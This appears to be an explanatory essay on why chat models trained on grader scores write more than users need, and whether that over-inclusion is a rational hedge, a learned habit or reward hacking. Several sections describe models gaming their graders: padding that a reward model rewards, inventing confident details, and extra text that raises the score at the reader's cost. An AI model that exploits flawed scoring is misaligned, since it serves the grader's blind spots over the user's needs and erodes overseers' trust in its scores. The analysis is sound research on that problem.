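# Over-inclusion as a rational hedge when a model cannot tell what its grader wants

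## What over-inclusion is and how model responses are graded

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that were trained further on scores. The model writes responses, a grader rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of response more common. Assistants trained this way often write more than users ask for.

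Over-inclusion means that a response contains material the person asking did not need. Some of this material is padding, which repeats or elaborates without adding anything the reader needs. Some of it is caveats, which limit or qualify a claim or warn about its use. Sometimes the whole response is a covering answer, which addresses several possible readings of an ambiguous request.

Suppose someone making a salad types "How long do I boil an egg?" A lean answer is "Ten minutes, for a hard yolk." An over-inclusive response might run like this:

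| Sentence in the response | What it is |
|---|---|
| Boiling an egg is easy once you know the timing. | Padding |
| For a hard yolk, give it ten minutes in boiling water. | The answer |
| For a soft yolk, six minutes is enough. | Another reading of the question |
| If you meant poaching, without the shell, allow three to four minutes. | Another reading, and an unlikely one |
| Very large eggs take longer, and so do eggs at high altitude. | Caveat |
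| Pregnant women may need to avoid runny yolks. | Caveat |
| In short, the right time depends on how firm you like the yolk. | Padding |

Nothing in the longer response is false, but nobody needs its opening or close. Whether the other sentences are needed depends on who is asking. A person who wants a soft yolk needs the third sentence, and a cook in La Paz needs the warning about altitude.

Measuring over-inclusion therefore requires specifying what the person needed. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) chose 304 prompts that a very short reply can answer, wrote a "minimal sufficient answer" to each, and counted how many characters a model wrote beyond it. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" the minimal answer is "Jupiter", which is all that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, wrote. DeepSeek-v3.2 added the diameter, the mass, the composition,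 the Great Red Spot and a closing summary. Typical excess varied by an order of magnitude across the 76 models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest, at about 23 characters. A character count cannot separate padding from caveats, but these results show that a capable model need not produce the surplus.

On harder questions, models over-include far more than people do. For *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 363 questions about the languages engineers use to design chips, each with a human answer that the original asker had accepted. Engineers compared these answers with ones from GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5. They found redundant material, typically several alternative solutions, in 65.7% of the model answers and 4.4% of the human ones, and unneeded background or summaries in 69.1% and 5.8%. Despite the extra text, about half of the model answers failed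 to cover the accepted answer fully. Yet the engineers found the model's answer more readable in 58.3% of cases. The engineers knew from the questionnaire which answer came from a model, which may have biased their judgments, though hardly enough to explain such large differences between the model and human answers.

### Training on scores

Engineers call the model in training a policy, meaning a rule that turns prompts into responses. The grader is whatever scores those responses. In the standard recipe described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the policy learns to predict text and then to answer questions in the expected format before reinforcement learning begins. During reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the policy writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them, and an update makes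 higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by having it write 16 responses to each prompt. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, scored every response. An algorithm compared each score with the others in its group and adjusted the policy. For example, if the 16 responses average 0.6, one that scored 0.8 becomes more likely and one that scored 0.5 becomes less likely.

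The adjustment acts on parameters that all of the policy's responses share, so it makes kinds of response more likely, not just particular ones. If responses that end with a worked example tend to score above the group's average, the update raises the probability of worked examples on this prompt and similar ones. This happens whether the example itself earned the points or merely tended to accompany something that did. The process doesn't require the policy to represent a grader.

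### Three kinds of grader

The original graders are people, who typically read two responses to the same prompt and mark which is better and by how much, on a scale of perhaps five or eight steps. Training usually uses only which response was preferred. Lambert points out that the preferred response need not be correct, only better than the other one. Raters follow written instructions, which can be very detailed, but they also have tastes that the instructions don't mention.

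People are too slow to score every response in a long training run, so developers train a reward model: a model that learns from human comparisons to predict which response people prefer. It gives each response a single number. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, ties these numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance. The reward model's criteria are spread through its parameters rather than written as a list, and they blend the judgments of many raters who may have disagreed.

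The third kind of grader is a language model that scores the response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had language models draft rubrics of 7 to 20 items from reference answers. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3. In the simplest version, the grading model decides whether the response meets each item, and the score is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all the items.

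*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of an acceptable rubric for the request "Write Python code to parse CSV" (CSV is a plain-text format for tables). The rubric gives 5 points for correct parsing, 3 for handling commas inside quotation marks, and 2 for a brief usage example. Code that parses everything perfectly but has no usage example scores 8 out of 10, even though the user didn't ask for one.

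Other rubrics discourage over-inclusion. Lambert reprints one for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition, and one of its ten criteria rewards "avoiding unnecessary or irrelevant details". A careful reader could have guessed some of the other criteria from the request, such as the demand for exactly five artifacts, but would have found it much harder to guess whether brevity would count.

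### What the policy can see

The policy has to guess what the grader wants because its input does not include the grading criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the policy receives only the user's prompt during training, while the grading model receives the prompt, the response and the rubric. The score is given after the response is complete and is used to update the policy's parameters, so the policy never receives it as a message it could read. The situation is much the same with human raters and reward models, since the raters' instructions are not normally in the prompt and a reward model has no list of criteria that could be included.

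So when the policy writes a response, it can rely only on the prompt and whatever earlier scores have left in its parameters. Those scores can have a large effect. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by sampling responses with the rubric in the policy's instructions, then measuring how probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. Over training, the gap between the probabilities with and without the rubric closely tracked the scores of a stricter panel of judges. While training was going well, the gap narrowed, meaning that the policy wrote increasingly as though it had been given the rubric.

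What a model has learned about its grader can also go out of date. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says that these signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. In April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery, and it withdrew the resulting model within days. Nothing in a user's prompt would have shown that the weights had changed.

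A user can state some criteria in the prompt, for instance by writing "one word only." This leaves the model less to guess, but the grader may still apply other criteria.

### Three uncertainties

"The model was uncertain" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument about over-inclusion turns on which of them is meant.

A model can be uncertain about the facts even when it understands the request and knows how its reply will be graded. Suppose a grader asks, "What was the population of Iceland in the 1901 census? Reply with the number only", and the model knows the grader will check the reply against the published figure. If the model doesn't know the population, that is its only uncertainty.

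Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Georgia? One word" and is known to give full marks for the capital of the place they had in mind and none for anything else. A model may know both Tbilisi and Atlanta and still be unable to tell which one the user wants. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) formally defines a request as ambiguous when more than one valid answer fits it and the user's preferences, once stated, narrow the valid answers to one. Those preferences include only what the user cares about, and any reasonable assumption will do for everything else. A response that covers real alternatives can therefore still be over-inclusive if the user would have been happy with any of them.

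**Uncertainty about what the grader rewards.** For the third case, suppose a model can write the parser in the CSV request and knows that the user wants working code. It still can't tell whether a usage example will earn two points, earn nothing, or lose a point for clutter. Grader uncertainty means not knowing, at the time of writing, which criteria the grader will apply or how it will weigh them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses P(R | x) for the probability of each possible rubric R given the prompt x. The survey uses this notation to classify ways of producing rubrics, but it can also describe a writer's guess about which rubric the grader will use.

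Outside constructed examples, the three are hard to separate. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that the ambiguity a model meets depends on what the model knows. A system with no information about the country of Georgia would find only one answer to a question about "Georgia", and so no ambiguity. In the paper's experiments, larger, more capable models tended to produce more of a question's valid answers. Meaning and grading are also hard to separate, because a grader scoring a response to an ambiguous question has to choose one reading or accept several, and its choice may not match the user's. An answer that covers several readings may therefore protect against misreading the user, or against a grader who misreads the user.

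These kinds of uncertainty are hard to measure separately. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) took 539 questions and wrote each in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. The study tested 16 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on five models, and every method did worse once questions went beyond the single-answer kind. Asking the model to state its own confidence was among the best methods on single-answer questions, where it scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect sorting of good answers from bad. It scored only 0.26 on questions with several acceptable answers. On vague questions, the estimates of uncertainty tended to be too low. The marking differed between versions, since only a request for clarification counted as correct on a vague question, but the study did not treat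 doubt about the marking as a separate source of uncertainty. So an experiment that finds longer responses when a model is "uncertain" has not yet shown which kind of uncertainty is responsible, and uncertainty about the grader is the kind it is least likely to have measured.

### The question

Over-inclusion might be a best response to uncertainty about the grader. If a usage example could earn two points and has little downside, a writer who cannot see the rubric does well to include one. Over-inclusion might instead exploit the grader, with the extra text raising the score through some flaw in the grading without helping the user. Or it might be a trained habit, which earned reward at some point in training and persists whatever the current grader rewards.

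These explanations are hard to separate because training can make a model act as if it were hedging, even if it never weighs what the grader might want. Suppose a policy is trained on thousands of coding prompts, and only some of the rubrics reward usage examples. Training pushes it towards whatever scores best on average across those rubrics, which is often what a careful calculation under uncertainty would recommend. Reading the finished response is not enough to tell the explanations apart, so researchers need to change the grader, or what the prompt discloses about it, and check whether the extra material goes away.

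## When adding material raises the expected score

Changing the grader is informative only if we know how a hedging writer would react. Suppose a writer cares only about the score and can't see the criteria. We can use a short calculation from decision theory to work out how much extra material the writer should include. The calculation treats a response as a collection of separate items. In a reply to the CSV request, these might be the parser, a usage example and a note on file encodings.

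### The inclusion rule

Suppose a writer is deciding whether to include an item. Let p be the writer's probability that the grader wants it, w the points it earns if so, and c the expected points lost by including it, whether or not the grader wants it. Part of c is whatever the grader deducts for length or clutter. Another part is the risk of error. If the writer has a 5% chance of getting the item wrong and the grader deducts two points for a mistake, that adds 0.1 to c. The reader's wasted time counts toward c only if the grader deducts points for it.

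Suppose the grader simply adds up the points. Leaving the item out scores nothing. Including it gains w − c with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so on average it brings

p(w − c) − (1 − p)c = pw − c

The writer should therefore include the item exactly when pw is greater than c. The usage example in the CSV rubric was worth two points. If adding it takes half a point off the score, the writer should include it when they think the chance that the rubric rewards it is above one in four.

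A heavily weighted item can be worth including even when it is unlikely to count. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used and a penalty of 0.2 per added item, an essential item (weight 1.0) is worth including if it has a 0.25 probability of counting. An optional item (weight 0.3) is not, even at a probability of 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.3 is only 0.18.

When c is zero, the writer should include everything that has any chance of counting, without needing to estimate p, because an extra item can raise the score and can't lower it. If no grader rewards padding, its p is zero and including it can't raise the score. So the rule can explain usage examples, caveats and second readings, but it explains padding only where graders reward it.

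The rule does not depend on disliking risk. The quantity pw − c is an average, so a writer who is indifferent between a certain point and a coin flip for two points follows the same rule. Where added text carries a penalty, including a doubtful item is the riskier choice, because leaving it out guarantees zero and including it can lose c. The items also need not be independent. If graders who want a usage example usually want tests as well, the average total is still the sum of the separate averages.

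### A ten-item example

Suppose a prompt suggests ten items, each worth one point if the grader wants it. The writer estimates the probability that the grader wants each item as 0.9 for three of them, 0.4 for another three, and 0.1 for the remaining four. On average, the grader wants 2.7 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 4.3 items. The table compares this writer with one who has seen the criteria and includes only the items that earn points.

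| Cost per item | Items from the uncertain writer | Expected score | Average items from the informed writer | Expected score | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.44 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 2.15 | 0.95 |

If there is no penalty for adding items, the uncertain writer includes all ten. With a penalty of 0.2 per item, the writer drops the four unlikely items, because each would add only 0.1 expected points. The remaining six add 3.9 expected points and incur 1.2 points in penalties. With a penalty of 0.5 per item, the writer also drops the three middling items, and the last three add 2.7 expected points and incur 1.5 points in penalties.

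Uncertainty about the grader lengthens a response only when the penalty for extra text is below 0.4. Below that threshold, the uncertain writer includes at least six items, compared with an average of 4.3 for the informed writer. Above it, the uncertain writer includes at most three and leaves out items that the grader quite often wanted. Anyone who explains long answers by uncertainty about the grader is therefore also assuming that the penalty is low.

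The last column shows the value of information, which is the most points a writer should give up to learn the criteria, for instance by asking. Knowing the criteria saves c on every item the writer would have included for no credit, and gains w − c on every item the writer would have wrongly left out. The three middling items, at 0.4, account for about half of the gain when c is 0.2 and nearly two-thirds when c is 0.5. When c is 0, knowing the criteria adds nothing, because including everything already collects every point.

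These figures assume that the writer's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that graders want 40% of the items to which the writer gives 0.4. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) cites the general result that acting on calibrated probabilities is optimal for maximising an average. With poorly calibrated probabilities, the same rule can lower the score. A writer who gave the four unlikely items a chance of 0.3 would include all ten when the penalty is 0.2, and would average 2.3 points instead of 2.7. That response is too long even for its grader, even though the writer was sincerely hedging.

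### All-or-nothing grades

Some graders give no partial credit. Suppose a response passes if it contains everything the grader wants and fails otherwise, with no deduction for extras. Including all ten items then guarantees a pass. If the writer leaves out the four unlikely ones, the response passes only when the grader wants none of them, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, if the four are independent. Omitting them therefore loses about a third of the passes, even though they supplied less than a tenth of the expected points under additive grading. Omitting the three middling items as well multiplies the probability of passing by 0.6³, which reduces it to about 0.14.

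A length penalty does little to discourage this. If a pass earns ten points and each included item deducts 0.5, including all ten items scores 5.0 points on average, including the six most likely scores about 3.6, and including only the three most likely scores slightly below zero. Under additive grading with the same penalty, including three items scored best. Each item also adds more to the chance of a pass as the response nears completeness. An unlikely item adds 0.07 when the other three unlikely items are missing and 0.10 when they are present.

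A grader who demands an exact match also fails a response for an unwanted extra, which gives the writer a strong reason to leave doubtful items out. As Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, the writer's best choice is then the most probable complete list. In the ten-item example, with independent items, that list contains only the three most likely items. It matches exactly about 10% of the time, and no other list matches more often.

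Links between items, which made no difference under additive grading, can now determine which response is best. Suppose 40% of graders want bare code, 30% want a usage example and a test, and 30% want a usage example and a note on speed. If wrong inclusions and wrong omissions carry equal penalties, a writer who judges each extra separately adds only the usage example, because most graders want it. Under exact matching, that response never passes because no grader wants the usage example alone, while bare code passes 40% of the time. If graders check only that everything they want is present, a writer with the same beliefs should include all three extras, which always passes.

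### The F1 grade

The F1 score charges for unwanted material without setting a price per item. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and when all items have equal weight it comes to

F1 = 2 × (wanted items included) / (items included + items wanted)

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that to maximise expected F1, a writer should include an item when its probability of being correct is at least half of the best F1 the writer can achieve. The rough argument is that adding an item with probability p adds 2p to the numerator of F1, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises if 2p is greater than its current value, or equivalently if p is greater than F1/2. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same threshold by setting a derivative to zero.

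Suppose a grader pools many responses like the ten-item one and computes a single F1 score for all of them. Including three items per response gives a score of about 0.74, including six gives 0.76, and including all ten gives 0.60. Six is best, and half of its score is 0.38, which falls between the middling items at 0.4 and the unlikely ones at 0.1, consistent with the rule.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities and knowledge of how they are distributed over the whole pool, because the threshold depends on the best achievable score. Waegeman and colleagues note that for a single short list, the best choice has no closed formula, and the simpler algorithms for finding it assume that the items are independent. Pooling matters even if they are. On one ten-item response, the exact expected F1 is 0.748 for six items and 0.747 for three, so a choice that looked clear across the pool is nearly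 a tie. However, *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that even an uncalibrated score can yield the best F1 with the right cutoff, as long as it ranks items in the same order as their true probabilities. The writer could find that cutoff by trial and error.

The threshold depends on the pool, so the same item may be worth including in one pool and not in another. Lipton and colleagues describe an item with a probability of 0.1. If it is the most likely item in its pool, the writer should include it. If it is among a great many items at 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, the threshold is close to 1/3, and the writer should leave it out. Under the additive rule, the threshold is c/w regardless of what else is on the list.

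When every item looks equally likely to be wanted, a writer also maximises expected F1 by including all of them, however rare wanted items are. With ten candidates of which exactly one is right, naming one at random averages 0.10, while naming all ten scores 2/11, or 0.18. Lipton and colleagues studied this in the labelling of medical articles, where a system chooses from 26,853 subject terms. When the system lacks the clues that would identify a rare term, maximising F1 term by term leads it to apply that term frequently, a result they call "far from desirable". So a grade that counts precision, as some training rewards do, can still favour over-inclusion if the writer can't tell the candidates apart.

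Choosing items to suit one scoring rule would be a mistake if the grader used the other. Waegeman and colleagues considered a writer who minimises the number of wrong decisions about individual items, and so includes each item that is more likely than not to belong. They showed that for lists of more than two items, this can lower expected F1 by up to 0.5, which is half the scale.

### Search results for an unknown searcher

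Search engine developers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. When someone types "Trojan horse", the query doesn't show whether they mean the malware or the wooden horse at Troy, but the engine still has to fill a page of results.

Search engines traditionally rank documents by their probability of being relevant, which maximises the expected number of relevant documents. In *Less is More*, Chen and Karger (2006) argued that this is the wrong goal when one relevant document would satisfy the searcher. If the engine guesses the wrong meaning of the query, every result on the page can be irrelevant. They proposed optimising the expected value of whatever metric matters. When the goal was to find at least one relevant document, they chose the most promising document first, then chose each later one on the assumption that all the earlier ones were irrelevant. This produces varied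 results without an explicit rule for variety. For the query "Trojan horse", assuming that the malware pages are irrelevant makes the wooden horse a more likely meaning.

They tested this on 249 search topics for which human assessors had already judged the documents. Hedging raised the share of topics with at least one relevant document in the top ten from 79.1% to 83.5%, but lowered the share of relevant documents among those ten from 33.3% to 26.9%. When they aimed instead for pages on which all ten documents were relevant, the share of topics with such pages rose from 2.0% to 8.4%, but the share with at least one relevant document fell to 67.1%.

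Another of their tests comes closer to uncertainty about a grader. For 50 topics, two people independently judged which documents were relevant, and they sometimes disagreed. On average, the traditional ranking included at least one relevant document for 1.28 of the two people, compared with 1.62 for the method that assumed earlier failures. Varying the results helped the engine satisfy both people without information about whose judgment it had to meet.

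Chen and Karger anticipated the complaint that optimising the metric "teaches to the test". They replied that gaming happens when a metric fails to measure what people want, and that finding one relevant document is sometimes exactly what people want. That defence depends on the metric measuring what people want, so it would not cover a writer who pads because the grader rewards length.

Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, put numbers on the searcher's intent. Their example was "Flash", which could mean Adobe's software, the hero Flash Gordon or a village in England. If 60% of searchers want the software, it might seem fair to give it six of the ten places. But after the official Adobe page, five more pages about the software add very little. They therefore chose the set of documents S that maximises the chance that the average searcher finds something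 useful:

P(S) = Σ P(m) × [1 − Π (1 − V(d, m))]

P(m) is the probability that the searcher has meaning m in mind, and V(d, m) is the probability that document d satisfies a searcher who means m. The sum runs over meanings and the product over the documents in S. The product is the chance that every document fails, so the bracket is the chance that at least one succeeds.

In their worked example, one meaning has a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. The best document for the common meaning satisfies half of the people who want it, so it adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The next best document for that meaning would satisfy a fifth of the people the first one left unsatisfied, so it would add only 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. A document that satisfies a third of the people who want the rarer meaning adds 0.10, so it takes second place. By the same method, the best five documents include three for the rarer meaning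 and satisfy 63% of searchers. Five documents for the common meaning would satisfy 49%.

This one-at-a-time method is optimal when each document serves only one meaning. If documents can serve several, finding the best set is computationally hard, but the method still achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible value. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a document adds less to a longer list than to a shorter one. Under the all-or-nothing grade, by contrast, each item added more as the list filled up. How much over-inclusion helps therefore depends heavily on whether the grader accepts one good answer or requires all of them.

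The search engine had a fixed number of places, so adding variety meant replacing other documents and the page stayed the same length. A chatbot can simply write more, so applying the theory to its responses requires a stopping rule. The inclusion rule provides one, since it adds the next item only while the marginal gain exceeds c. With a penalty of c = 0.05 per document, Agrawal and colleagues' example would stop at four documents, because the fifth adds only about 0.044.

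### Naming several candidates

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories, such as patients to diseases. It normally names one category, but a set-valued classifier may name several when it is unsure. Researchers who study set-valued prediction therefore have to decide how to score longer lists.

*Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) covers most of the earlier proposals with one formula. A list of s candidates scores g(s) if it contains the right answer and zero otherwise, where g(s) never increases as the list gets longer. The expected score is therefore g(s) multiplied by the total probability of the candidates on the list. For any given length, the classifier should name the most probable candidates, so it only has to decide how many to include.

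Suppose three diagnoses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected scores under three versions of g are:

| Grade | Score for a correct list of s | Name one | Name two | Name three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 2/(1 + s) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1/s | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Scoring by recall alone favours naming every candidate, precision alone favours naming one, and F1 favours naming two. Mortier and colleagues proved that if a correct list of s candidates always earns less than 1/s when s is greater than 1, naming just the most likely candidate is the only optimal choice, whatever the probabilities. Hedging can therefore raise the expected score only if the reward falls more slowly than 1/s as the list grows.

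With only two candidates, naming both guarantees an F1 score of 2/3, so it beats naming just the likelier one when that one's probability is below 2/3. Del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde (2009) derived this rule in *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers*. They also warned against shortcuts such as always naming the top three, or naming candidates until their total probability reaches a fixed level. The right stopping point varies from case to case because it depends on how the next candidate's probability compares with the total so far.

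All of these schemes give a wrong candidate no credit, but in practice some wrong answers are more useful than others. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, describe a drone that looks for leaf disease on farms and calls an expert. If it names the wrong disease but calls the right expert, the prediction is still useful. They extend the rewards for lists to such cases while keeping the best list easy to compute.

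The theory assumes that exactly one candidate is right. That assumption fits the readings of an ambiguous request, which mostly exclude one another, better than it fits the items in a rubric, since a response can earn credit for ten of them at once.

### Writers who dislike risk

Whether a risk-averse writer includes more than a risk-neutral one depends on how the grader scores the response.

Suppose a grader starts from zero, awards 1 point for each item the grader wants, and deducts 0.2 points for every item included. A writer has 0.2 points and is considering an item that has a 0.4 probability of being wanted. Including it brings the total to 1 if the grader wants it and 0 if not, for an average of 0.4, so a risk-neutral writer includes it. A cautious writer might value a total at its square root, so that each further point matters less. Including the item is then worth 0.4 on average,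 while stopping at 0.2 is worth about 0.45, so the cautious writer leaves it out.

Now suppose the grader starts from full marks and deducts one point for each wanted item that is missing and 0.5 for each item present, wanted or not. If the probability that an item is wanted is again 0.4, leaving it out loses 0.4 points on average and including it loses 0.5, so a risk-neutral writer leaves it out. A writer who dislikes large deductions more than proportionally might square each one before averaging. Leaving the item out then counts as 0.4 × 1² = 0.4 and including it as 0.5² = 0.25, so this writer includes it. The extra text works like insurance, because the writer accepts a certain loss of 0.5 points to avoid a possible loss of one.

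A worst-case writer, who picks the response with the best worst outcome, takes both tendencies to extremes. When the grader awards points and added text carries any penalty, the worst outcome of including a doubtful item is losing c, so the writer leaves it out however likely it is to count. When the grader deducts points for omissions, the writer includes every item that might be wanted, as long as adding it loses fewer points than omitting a wanted item would.

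Whether a worst-case writer adds material also depends on which outcomes the writer considers. One who thinks that a usage example might lose a point for clutter omits it, while one who dismisses that penalty as too unlikely can include it. Conformal prediction offers a systematic way to choose which outcomes to consider, by producing a set that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains, such a set does not give probabilities for its members, so a worst-case rule is a natural fit. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that choosing a suitable set and then preparing for the worst case within it is optimal for people who want a high-probability guarantee about their result.

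The effect of risk aversion is clearer when an answer can name several candidates. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) compares two physicians, one who always lists every possible disease and one who names a single disease at random. If a list of s diseases scores 1/s when it includes the right one, both physicians have the same average score. But the first physician's score never varies, so anyone with even a slight aversion to risk prefers it.

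How much more it is worth is a matter of preference, and modest differences in the value chosen can change which approach scores higher. On a data set with two categories, Zaffalon and colleagues compared a conventional classifier with a cautious one that could name both. When the cautious one named both, the conventional one was right 59% to 65% of the time, depending on the amount of training data. Naming both scored higher when they valued it at 0.65, but they note that a value of 0.6 would have slightly favoured the conventional classifier.

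Caution also becomes less advantageous over many predictions. Zaffalon and colleagues observe that a patient cares about one diagnosis, while a trader who makes many transactions a day can accept a loss on the next one. For the two kinds of risk aversion they analysed, the benefit of listing every option over guessing at random grows over the first few predictions and then shrinks towards zero.

A language model in training is closer to the trader, since training favours what scores well on average, even if individual scores vary widely. Risk aversion is therefore a weak explanation for over-inclusion that a model learned in training. The inclusion rule also doesn't depend on risk aversion, because an additive grader who penalises extra text only slightly is enough to make adding material the better choice.

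## Telling a hedge from exploitation and from habit

If a grader penalizes extra text only slightly, a long response gets the same reward whether the model wrote it as a hedge, to exploit the grader, or out of habit. Telling these causes apart therefore requires knowing what would make the model leave out the extra material and whether that material helps the reader.

A writer hedges by including an item because someone might want it. If the writer learned that nobody wanted the item, they would have no reason to keep it.

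Exploitation, or reward hacking, raises the score while moving the response away from what the score was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks that use a flawed scoring rule from those that use a gap in the environment, such as a software bug. Over-inclusion would be the first kind, as in the example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) of a model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates verbosity with quality.

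A trained habit persists regardless of what the model now believes about its grader. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, calls such behaviours "reward-instilled reflexes" and contrasts them with "flexible reward-pursuit", which changes when the conversation provides new evidence. For example, a model shows a reflex when it can explain exactly why a user dislikes a phrase and then uses the phrase again.

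Whether over-inclusion is a hedge or a habit depends on what would change the behaviour. Exploitation depends instead on the gap between the score and its purpose, and it doesn't require intent. nostalgebraist complains that calling something "reward hacking" means blaming the optimiser for a fault in the score, but a response can exploit a grader in this sense without anyone being to blame.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured that gap. They trained small policies against one reward model and used the average score from two stronger ones as a proxy for true quality. After putting both scores on a common scale, they subtracted quality from the training score and called the difference rent. If the training score rises by two units during training and quality rises by one, half of the gain is rent. In their experiments, rent made up between 41% and 66%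 of the gain, and quality levelled off rather than falling. The stronger reward models may share some flaws with the weaker one, and the method would count gains from exploiting those flaws as quality.

### The case for the hedge

The argument that over-inclusion is a rational hedge has four premises:

1. When the model writes a response, it can't see the grading criteria, or they vary unpredictably.
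2. Leaving out a wanted item costs more expected score than including an unwanted one.
3. Training selects responses for their expected score.
4. The model has no cheaper way to learn the criteria.

If all four are true, including doubtful material is the best response to the grader.

A policy can learn what its grader rewards without seeing the criteria, which is the main weakness of the first premise. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about 300 things that don't exist, including studies, laws and companies. Before reinforcement learning, the two policies invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. Training against a reward model that favoured confident specifics raised these figures to 97% and 100%. Training against one that favoured displays of diligence cut them to 17% and 30%, but those policies also stopped answering most ordinary factual questions, typically explaining how to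 look up the answer instead. None of the policies saw any criteria, yet each came to write in the way its reward model favoured. After long training against one fixed reward model, a policy has little uncertainty left to hedge against. The premise is much safer when each prompt has its own rubric and gives few clues to it.

The inclusion rule also depends on the probability that an item is wanted, which the second premise leaves out. Even if including a wanted item gains 0.8 points and including an unwanted one loses only 0.2, an item with a 10% chance of being wanted isn't worth including, because the expected gain is 0.08 and the expected loss is 0.18.

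A more serious difficulty is that graders might penalise extra text lightly either because it does readers little harm or because they fail to notice clutter. In the second case, the penalty is light only because the grading is flawed, as in the exploitation account. Showing that graders penalise length too lightly therefore doesn't favour the hedge over exploitation.

Training also strengthens text that merely accompanied high scores, which counts against the third premise. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* makes this argument about chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In one experiment, a model learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as favouring Canadians. It followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. When Andy Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6%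 of the time, or 81.3% with instructions that no longer asked for reasoning. The post concludes that the reasoning was mostly a leftover and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But a drop of 18 to 26 points is large for a two-way choice, so the reasoning may have helped the model follow the rule.

*Backtracking is Decorative* offers cleaner evidence. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Actually" and try another approach. Removing the internal signal behind these interruptions roughly halved their number without changing accuracy in several model families. Both results concern a model's reasoning rather than its final response, where a grader is more likely to penalize surplus text. Still, they show that text can survive training without contributing to the score, so its presence alone doesn't prove that it helps the score.

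The fourth premise leaves out the option of asking. In the ten-item example, knowing the criteria was worth 0.74 points when each item carried a 0.2-point penalty, so asking would score better than guessing if the question lowered the score by less than 0.74. A model can also give the lean answer and offer to add the rest. But if training scores a single response per prompt, the grader scores the question itself and the model gets no reply. The premise can therefore hold during training but fail in use, when the user can answer.

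Even if all four premises hold, they show only that over-inclusion is best for the score. Ruling out exploitation requires a fifth premise, that the model includes the extra material because it may be wanted, not because the grader wrongly gives credit for it. That premise still isn't quite enough, because a grader can credit every item correctly and still penalize the clutter too little.

### Who pays for the extra text

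Suppose a grader credits a usage example only when the user needs one, and the chance of that is 0.4. A needed example is worth two points to the user and earns two points from the grader, so including one brings each an average of 0.8 points. The example also takes up time and attention worth one point to the user, whether or not it is needed, but the grader deducts only 0.2. Including it therefore raises the expected score by 0.6 and leaves the user worse off by 0.2 on average.

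The writer in this example is hedging, since they don't know whether the user needs the example and would drop it on learning that the user doesn't. The response also exploits the grader, because it gains score at the user's expense. If k is the cost to the reader, this happens whenever

c < pw < k

If pw is above k, the burden on the reader, the hedge serves the reader too. If pw is below c, the grader's penalty, the writer leaves the item out. If pw is between c and k, including the item is both a hedge and exploitation. In this example, that overlap is ruled out only if the grader's penalty is at least as large as the reader's burden. Most graders have no reason to find the extra reading a burden, since a human rater is there to read and a reward model loses no time by it.

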